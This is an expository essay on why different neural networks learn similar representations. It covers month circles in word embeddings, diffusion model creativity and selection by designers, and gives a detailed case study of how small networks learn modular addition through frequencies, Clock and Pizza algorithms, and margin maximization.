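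Their experiments support a weaker claim, that the choice of pairs affects agreement. With the texts and text network held fixed, training on two captions of one picture usually led to better alignment with an image network than training on two fragments of one caption. A text network with 109 million weights reached a nearest-neighbor score of 0.184, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion. Networks that met the theorem's conditions exactly would differ only by a rotation and score 1, far above both of these scores.

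### Structure in the data

Language models of various architectures represent the months of the year as points on a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this circle to a regularity in text. How often two months appear near each other, compared with chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January and March, for example, appear near each other about as often, compared with chance, as June and August do.

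One proof concerns *word embeddings*, simple models that give each word a list of numbers based only on which words occur together. If the association between two months depends only on the distance between them, the main patterns in the table of associations are sines and cosines. The first two coordinates of month number *m* are then proportional to cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which trace a circle. Further coordinates go around two, three or more times a year and are smaller, so they add ripples to the circle. If the association falls by a factor of about 2.7 over half a year, the twice-yearly coordinates are roughly half as large as the first pair, and the next are roughly a third as large.

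Karkada and colleagues also removed all co-occurrences between months from a table based on Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the correct order (they left out May, which is also a verb). The rest of the table contains the same information because other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. The deletion changes only 144 entries, while the seasonal pattern gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, so with enough of these words the missing entries hardly affect the result. This shows that a detail of the data is irrelevant to the behavior, which none of the other theories does.

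The proof covers only word embeddings, but Karkada and colleagues also found the predicted shapes in large language models, and take this to suggest that the principles behind them do not depend on architecture. The match is good evidence that the regularity in text is the source of the circle. It doesn't prove that a transformer's attention, or its ability to interpret words in context, makes no difference, because the derivation leaves these out. The derivation also covers only concepts with something like a position, such as dates and places, so it does not yet explain why networks agree about other concepts, such as wolves.

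### Locality and symmetry in diffusion models

Explaining why different diffusion models turn the same noise into the same picture poses a special problem. A diffusion model learns to correct noisy pictures so that they look more like its training photographs. If it learned these corrections perfectly, it would produce only copies of those photographs. Models that produce new pictures must therefore depart from the perfect corrections, and models that produce the same new pictures must depart from them in the same way.

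Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derive this shared failure from two properties of convolutional networks. The first is *locality*, which means that the correction to a pixel depends only on the patch of the picture around it. The second is *translation equivariance*, which means that shifting the picture shifts the corrections by the same amount. They calculate the best corrections that a model with these limitations could make. These corrections pull each patch toward similar patches in the training photographs, wherever in the frame those patches occur. The result is a mosaic of pieces from different photographs.

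The formula contains no trained weights, and its only adjustable quantity is the patch size at each stage of generation. On four sets of images, it predicted the individual pictures that trained convolutional networks produced, with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 (1 would be perfect) for the best-matching network on each set. For small convolutional networks, the theory nearly passes all four tests. It specifies the shared features and derives the pictures from them without using the seed, and its predictions were compared with the networks' output picture by picture.

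The match is weaker outside this class. For U-Nets with attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other, the median r² on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.77. Architecture also matters somewhat within the class. On small photographs of faces, the version of the theory with both properties worked best for ResNets, and the one with only locality worked best for U-Nets. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that U-Nets produced less sharp pictures after a change in the number of channels, the parallel sets of numbers that each layer computes. It concludes that neither the statistics of the data nor locality can explain the pictures without the rest of the architecture. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) studies only U-Nets, on the grounds that comparing architectures in a controlled way is "delicate".

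The theory also does not cover the transformer in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because nothing in a transformer's design restricts a pixel to its surroundings. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites evidence that trained vision transformers can be even more translation equivariant than convolutional networks, which have this property by design, but imperfectly, because of errors in how they sample the image. If transformers acquire through training what convolutional networks get from their design, the two kinds might share the features that Kamb and Ganguli's calculation needs. The theory would then need an explanation of why training gives transformers these features. Wilson suggests a general preference for solutions that can be described compactly, which is a plausible reason but not a derivation of the pictures.

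### Filtering by designers

According to all the theories so far, something about the networks or their training makes them agree. A rival explanation is that designers keep only the architectures that perform well, and that the discarded ones would have behaved differently. Huh and colleagues concede that some bias of this kind exists. Such a filter, like the admission rule in Sober's classroom, could explain why the published networks agree without explaining why any one of them has the representation it does.

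Selecting systems for their performance on some inputs does not by itself make them agree on others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a toy example while discussing why learning works at all. Each creature in a huge population computes a function that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. On three days the creatures receive the inputs 4, 8 and 11, and only those that return the same number survive. The survivors all agree on these three inputs, but if the original population contained every possible function equally often, two survivors will agree on a new input only one time in 19, as often as before the filtering. They will agree more often only if the original population already favored some functions over others.

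Designers similarly choose image classifiers for their accuracy, not for having the same neighbors as other networks. Choosing for accuracy can explain the shared neighbors only if a network can hardly be accurate without them, or if designers tried only similar designs.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) develop the first possibility in *Contravariance Theory*. They argue that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions a network of a given size can find, so the more alike those solutions must be. They prove a version of this for networks with similar layouts. If two such networks match up to a linear map in two successive layers, then the individual neurons they actually use for the task must also match. For example, if a layer has 100 neurons and no network could solve the task using fewer than 80 of them, at least 80 have counterparts in the other network. They also prove that a match in the last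 layer extends back to the earlier ones.

The theorems explain how agreement spreads through a network, but they assume that the last layers already agree. They also require *minimal* networks, which have few spare neurons. Few neurons match across GPT-2 models with different seeds, which suggests that these models do not meet the conditions for a strong match, either because they have many spare neurons or because they do not match closely enough in the first place.

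The second possibility, that designers tried only similar designs, is plausible. Vision transformers and ResNets look very different, but in both, each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. If this feature makes their representations alike, it explains the representations in each network, and the designers' habits explain only why the feature is common. Designers' choice of architectures also cannot explain why networks of the same architecture agree when trained from different random seeds, unless someone discarded the runs that turned out differently.

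### Features common to all

Simon and colleagues find universality encouraging because they think behavior shared by many systems "should depend primarily on the features common to all". One could read this claim as an inference, a definition or a hope.

Inferring this from observed agreement is invalid because systems can behave alike for different reasons, like the families with the sloping beds, or because of how someone selected them, like the children in the classroom.

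The sentence is true by definition if "universal" behavior means behavior that the differences between systems do not affect, since such behavior depends on what the systems have in common. But then measuring the same behavior in many networks doesn't yet show that it is universal. That also requires evidence that the differences between the networks don't affect it, which the sentence seemed to offer.

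The sentence is best read as a hope, and a reasonable one. It follows the condition that the mechanisms in large models really are universal, and "primarily" leaves room for exceptions. It tells researchers where to look first, but not what they will find, because networks have many features in common. The theories that aim to explain agreement pick out quite different ones:

| Theory | Common feature | Proved for | What still matters |
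|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | Many neurons with independent random weights | Untrained layers | Activation function |
| Noise in SGD | A training method that favors small pushes on the weights | Deep linear networks | Weight decay, transformed labels |
| Identifiability | Identical predictions | Networks with a certain kind of output step | Whether training reaches the same predictions |
| Structure in text | Associations that depend only on distance | Word embeddings | Possibly context and attention |
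| Locality and symmetry | Corrections based on nearby pixels | The best possible corrections under these limits | Attention layers, treatment of image borders |

Lange and Reutlinger could accept the sentence as the outline of an explanation, but they would ask which common features are meant and how to derive the behavior from them. Batterman and Rice would object that it assumes, without explaining, that the features the networks don't share have little effect. For networks, these two demands largely overlap, because a derivation that covered both U-Nets and transformers, and used nothing that distinguishes them, would satisfy the first and most of the second. It would leave open Batterman and Rice's further question of why such different networks have the common features at all, and here the history of their design may be the right answer.

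### The comparison with the renormalization group

Simon and colleagues liken universal behavior in networks to critical phenomena and the renormalization group. They also compare it to separate species evolving similar solutions to similar problems.

For random features, the comparison with physics is exact. The similarity of two inputs is the average of *N* products, and each step groups these products in pairs and replaces each pair with its average. This is the step from the central limit theorem, except that it divides each sum by 2 instead of √2. It multiplies the *k*-th cumulant by 2^(1 − k), so it preserves the mean, halves the variance and reduces the third cumulant to a quarter of its value. Ten steps reduce the products from 1,024 neurons to a single number whose typical error is 1/32 of one neuron's. The fixed points are distributions with no spread, one for every possible mean.

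Differences between seeds are irrelevant deviations, which fade with each step. The activation function determines the mean, which each step multiplies by exactly 1, so the difference between 0.61 and 0.33 stays the same however wide the layers are.

The comparison between training and averaging is only an analogy for trained networks of different architectures. Training can lead from many starting points to similar results, as it does in deep linear networks. But a training step changes the weights of one network, much as rolling to the bottom of a bowl changes the position of one marble, whereas an averaging step replaces a description with a coarser one.

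An exact comparison of a U-Net and a transformer would require an averaging step that applies to both, produces the same kind of description from each, and shows how quickly the differences between them shrink. None of the theories above includes such a step. Physicists who compare a fluid with a magnet have a similar problem, but they can at least describe both with one quantity, the order parameter φ. Deep learning theorists do not yet have an equivalent quantity for U-Nets and transformers.

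## One task on which both questions can be asked

On a clock face, four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a dial with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 comes to 37. Researchers have trained many small neural networks on this task, examined the internal workings of some of them, and proved theorems about what such networks learn. They can therefore explain, at least in part, both why one network adds as it does and why many networks add in similar ways.

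### One network taken apart

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task, using a random 30 percent of the 12,769 input pairs. The network soon gave the right answer for the training pairs but failed on the others. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

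By then, the network was placing numbers on circles. Each circle has a *frequency* *k*, and the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/113. The network stored the cosine and sine of this angle. With *k* = 1, the numbers go around the circle in their usual order. With *k* = 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn beyond the one before. Frequencies *k* and 113 − *k* give mirror images of the same circle, so there are 56 different frequencies. This network relied on the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

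To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. With w = 2πk/113, it uses the identity

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

and the matching one for the sine. The attention layer and the neurons after it compute the products. The last step gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is a weighted sum over the five frequencies of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

A cosine is largest at zero, so the right answer gets the highest score.

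Nanda and colleagues found that this formula accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the error, while removing any other frequency did not. When they removed everything except the five, the error on unseen pairs fell by 70 percent. They also tracked the five frequencies through training and found that this mechanism formed gradually, before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

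This account of how one network gets from 100 and 50 to 37 is unusually complete, but it doesn't explain why training produced circles, or why it produced these five in particular.

### Why one frequency is not enough

With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbors on the dial score cos(2π/113), or 0.9985. Choosing another frequency doesn't help because 113 is prime, so a different *k* only rearranges the numbers around the circle and always puts some wrong answer next to the right one. For *k* = 14, the answer that is off by 8 is next to the right one, since 14 × 8 = 112, which is one short of 113.

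Different frequencies have different near misses, however, so adding their scores separates the answers. The table gives the scores with equal weights:

| Distance from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |
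| 48 | 0.945 | 0.672 | −0.864 | 0.540 | 0.849 | 2.14 |

(Nanda and colleagues make the same point with some of these figures, but their −0.56 for frequency 52 at a distance of 16 should be −0.65.) No wrong answer scores higher than 2.59, so the right answer leads by 2.41. If all the weight went to a single frequency, the lead would be 0.008. A network with one frequency would need scores about 300 times as large to produce the same lead. That would require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes.

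### What recurs and what varies

Nanda and colleagues trained four more transformers that differed from the first only in their seeds. All four used the same algorithm, but with different frequencies:

- 2, 9, 19 and 31
- 40, 44 and 53
- 31, 45, 49 and 52
- 17, 32, 42 and 51

No frequency occurs in more than two of the five networks.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the comparison to other tasks and to networks without attention. Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of things that combine in pairs according to certain rules. Another is the set of ways to reorder five objects, where doing one reordering after another gives a third. Chughtai and colleagues trained both kinds of network on seven groups, with four seeds each. They concluded that all the networks turn each element into a matrix, multiply the matrices and read the answer off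 the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle, and each frequency gives a different set of rotations.

But the networks differed in which sets of matrices they used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. Among 50 networks trained on reorderings of five objects, the most common result was to learn two of the six possible sets, though some networks learned more. Transformers consistently learned fewer than networks without attention. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish *strong universality*, in which all networks develop the same features, from *weak universality*, in which networks follow the same principles but develop somewhat arbitrary features. They found evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

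### The Clock and the Pizza

Even the algorithm can vary. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method of adding angles the Clock and report that similar transformers often use a different method, the Pizza.

An ordinary clock face can illustrate how the Pizza works. The midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint between 1 and 5. The midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the direction of 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 3 and 9. A network can therefore find a sum by checking which line the midpoint is on. This requires averages and absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, but no multiplication of the inputs.

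The method fails for opposite numbers. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the center of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums differ. On a dial with a prime number of positions, *p*, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close. The Pizza's score is

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are. For the modulus 59, which Zhong and colleagues used, it ranges from 1 when the inputs are equal down to 0.027. A network with several circles can compensate for a small first factor, because inputs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another.

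This difference in the scores makes it possible to tell the two algorithms apart. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a transformer with attention fixed at a constant value, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula only about 75 percent. They then trained many transformers with attention set anywhere between constant and fully adjustable. Weak attention led to the Pizza and strong attention to the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the Clock. Someone who had studied only Nanda and colleagues' transformer and concluded that its algorithm is why such networks can add would have mistaken an explanation of one network for an explanation of the class.

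The two algorithms do not cover every network either. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circles, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line. Some arranged them along looping figures like those made by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other, so a network that fails the test may still have frequencies. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study.

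### A description that covers both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

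Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use in this way, but frequencies can serve a similar purpose. On the circle with frequency 14, the nearest neighbors of a number *c* are c − 8 and c + 8, followed by c − 16 and c + 16. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbors an *approximate coset*. They prove that a first-layer neuron with a single frequency is active only when the right answer lies in a certain run. Each frequency has different runs, so the network can combine runs from several frequencies to single out the answer.

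They tested this description on transformers and networks without attention, with one to four layers. In many of these networks, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy. The description covers both the Clock and the Pizza because it leaves out how a network combines the two inputs, which is where those algorithms differ. However, the later layers of transformers needed an extra kind of wave that the other networks did not.

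Whether these networks "do the same thing" depends on how one describes them:

| What one compares | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Individual weights | No |
| Which frequencies they use | No, this varies with the seed |
| How many frequencies they use | Roughly, within one architecture |
| Clock or Pizza | Depends on attention and width |
| Combining runs of neighbors from several circles | Yes, in the networks McCracken and colleagues tested |
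| The answers they give | Yes, once they have learned the task |

The agreement in the last row is trivial, because a table that lists all 12,769 sums would give the same answers. The description by McCracken and colleagues rules out such a table and leads to a prediction about the number of frequencies. They prove that a few random frequencies are usually enough. By their formula, four frequencies have at least an even chance of giving the right answer a lead of 0.4 when the modulus is 113, and twelve have at least an even chance of giving it a lead of 1.2 when the modulus is a million. In their experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

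Their account of reorderings conflicts with that of Chughtai and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues cite work by Stander and colleagues, who trained networks under the same conditions and concluded that the networks sort reorderings into cosets instead of multiplying matrices. So researchers can disagree about which algorithm a class of networks shares even when the networks are small and researchers can inspect every weight.

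### Why such networks use frequencies at all

Many different sets of weights would solve the task. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains why training should favor those that use frequencies. A network's *margin* is the difference between the score of the right answer and the highest score of any wrong answer, for the pair of inputs where that difference is smallest. Larger weights increase the margin, so the paper compares networks whose weights have the same total size. It uses an earlier theorem that if training penalizes large weights very slightly and finds the best possible solution, that solution has the largest margin.

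For a certain kind of network, they prove that in every solution with the largest margin, each neuron uses a single frequency and the network as a whole uses every frequency.

Each neuron uses a single frequency because that maximizes its contribution to the average lead within the limit on size. A neuron has one list of weights for *a*, one for *b* and one for the answer. If the lists' phases line up at a given frequency, the neuron's contribution there is proportional to the product of their three strengths. The limit on size, however, applies to the sum of the squared strengths. Splitting a neuron evenly between two frequencies therefore multiplies each strength by 0.71 and each product of three by 0.35, so together the two frequencies contribute only 0.71 times as much as one would.

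The network needs many frequencies for the reason given earlier, that they have different near misses. With all 56, the cosines for any wrong answer add up to exactly −1/2, so no wrong answer comes closer than any other. If the weights of the frequencies are equal and add up to 1, the lead is:

| Frequencies | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 0.48 |
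| All 56 | 1.01 |

The proof does not depend on the starting weights, so it explains why networks with different seeds all use frequencies, as long as they reach the largest margin. It does not explain why different architectures all use them, because it covers only one. The network must have a single hidden layer with at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons (448 for the modulus 113), each of which squares its input. It must train on every pair of inputs, with an unusual measure of the weights' size that cubes the size of each neuron's weights before adding them up.

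The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed meets few of these conditions, and it uses 5 frequencies instead of the theorem's 56. It better fits the theorem's other conclusion, that each neuron has a single frequency, since one frequency explained over 85 percent of the variation in 433 of its 512 neurons. Morwani and colleagues also found that neurons in an ordinary ReLU network came close to having one frequency each, but not as close as neurons in networks that met their conditions.

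Some evidence suggests that squaring neurons are a reasonable stand-in for ReLU ones. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network and then replaced the ReLU with other functions. The network still got every answer right when its neurons squared their input or took its absolute value, but only about 4 percent right when they cubed it. This shows that the same weights work with either ReLU or squaring neurons, though not that training would find those weights with both.

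McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer use every frequency, as the theorem predicts, if each number has its own input. Adding a second hidden layer, or an *embedding* that first turns each number into an adjustable list of numbers, reduced the number of frequencies to a handful. They say they do not know why. The class question therefore has a good answer for one simple kind of network, but no complete answer for the range of networks that show the behavior.

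### Why a network uses the frequencies it does

A neuron with random starting weights contains a little of every frequency. He et al. studied how one frequency comes to dominate, mainly in networks with small starting weights and neurons that square their input. At first the neurons barely affect each other, and all the frequencies within each neuron grow at the same time. A frequency grows faster if it starts out stronger and its phases in the input and output weights start out nearly aligned.

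A small advantage at the start can decide which frequency a neuron ends up with. In the simplest case, with the phases aligned, a frequency's strength grows at a rate proportional to its square. If one frequency starts at 1.1 and another at 1, the weaker one has reached only about 10 by the time the stronger one reaches 100. He et al. call this a lottery, in which the starting weights are the tickets. To explain why a certain neuron ended up with frequency 7, one can point to its starting weights.

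But this explains the frequency of a single neuron, not the set of frequencies in a network. He and colleagues used 512 neurons and the modulus 23, which has 11 frequencies, and all 11 appeared. If each of the transformer's 512 neurons had settled on one of 56 frequencies independently, the chance of even one frequency being missing would have been below 1 percent, yet 51 were missing. The neurons must therefore have influenced each other's frequencies. They could plausibly have done so through the embedding, which they all share, and this would fit what McCracken and colleagues found when they added an embedding. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the main circles in their networks also grew from starting weights that happened to favor them. None of this work derives the transformer's five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, from its starting weights.

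A neuron also need not settle on one frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, studied a network with one ReLU neuron. For some starting weights, the neuron is active for a single pair of inputs and favors wrong answers for it. Training then weakens the neuron's response until it stops responding to any input, after which its weights stop changing. For the modulus 113, the neuron's strength can end up divided equally among all 56 frequencies, about 1.8 percent each. Such starting weights have a positive probability. This doesn't contradict Morwani and colleagues, whose theorem requires many neurons, and one neuron could not learn the task anyway. But it shows that training alone does not guarantee that a neuron will settle on one frequency. Which features training selects, and how often, is still an open problem.

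### Why neither answer gives the other

The margin cannot explain why the transformer uses frequency 14 rather than 15, because renumbering the dial with the right multiplier can turn any of the 56 frequencies into any other while keeping sums correct. For example, multiplying every number by 2 turns 1 into 2 and 57 into 1. Sums stay correct because 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), but a circle with frequency 14 in the old numbering has frequency 7 in the new one.

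The task is therefore the same for all frequencies. If the starting weights are drawn the same way for every number and the training pairs are chosen at random, every frequency has the same chance of ending up in the network. So what all the training runs have in common can't alone explain which frequencies a particular run will produce.

The argument depends on 113 being prime. With the modulus 66, multiplying by 2 sends both 0 and 33 to 0, so it is not a renumbering, and the frequencies are not all equivalent. McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained on this modulus tend to use frequencies that sort the numbers into exact cosets, so here the shared task gives some indication of which frequencies to expect. The encoding of the inputs can also make frequencies unequal. In an experiment in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), the pattern encoding each number contained three frequencies,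 one four times as strong as another, and the network learned its frequencies one at a time.

Explaining why one network behaves as it does also doesn't explain why the whole class shares that behavior. A complete record of how the transformer's weights changed during training would show frequency 14 growing while 15 faded, which would explain why this network uses 14. It would not show that other starting weights also lead to frequencies. That requires a result about all starting weights, or at least a wide range of them. He and colleagues have such a result for their simplified networks. On its own, it explains why neurons settle on single frequencies. Combined with one neuron's starting weights, it also explains why that neuron settled on its particular frequency.

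### Physics and biology

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks, as Nanda and colleagues did. Simon and colleagues propose the name *learning mechanics* for a mathematical theory of training that starts from first principles and closely predicts experimental results. They suggest that learning mechanics should be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology, and they expect the two to support each other.

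Modular addition suits this comparison well, at least with respect to methods. Nanda and colleagues dissected a network trained on the task, and Morwani and colleagues then derived from a general principle why its neurons should have the structure that Nanda's group found. Theorists might not have known what to derive without the dissection.

The physics and the biology can each help answer both questions. Chughtai and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues dissected many networks to find out what they share, as an anatomist compares the limbs of different mammals. A mathematical theory allowed He and colleagues to explain why one neuron has one frequency.

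The theory also falls short of the close prediction that Simon and colleagues hope for. It matches the simplified networks it describes, but it predicts 56 frequencies where the transformer has five. It also came after the experiments, so it explained the frequencies but did not predict them in advance.

### What carries over to a larger model

Suppose someone trains another transformer with the same design as the first but a new seed. Based on earlier results, it will probably use three to five frequencies, score its answers with cosines, and add by the Clock method, but nobody can predict which frequencies it will use.

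An intervention based on inspecting one network can fail completely in another that uses the same algorithm. Deleting frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 ruins the first transformer's performance. The same deletion should not harm the one that relies on 40, 44 and 53, because Nanda and colleagues found that removing everything outside a network's own frequencies reduced its error.

Knowledge of the class does make inspection easier. Researchers usually study how a mechanism forms by first analyzing the finished network and then going back to earlier stages of training, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues mention a method that doesn't require analyzing the finished network first. Since there are only 56 frequencies, one can remove each in turn during training and see which removal increases the error most. This works without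 knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, because one already knows that it will use some.

Much less carries over to large language models. *Alternating Gradient Flows* cites studies that found similar waves in these models when they do arithmetic. That is a good reason to look for the waves in a new model, but one would still have to find out which frequencies it uses, how it combines them, and whether the waves produce its answers, since a large model might also have memorized many sums.

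Modular addition is also unusual because we can derive the complete list of possible frequencies mathematically. Nobody has such a list for most of what language models do. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that there may be a "periodic table" of features for real tasks as well. Even with such a table, we would have to examine a model to learn which of the listed features it contains.
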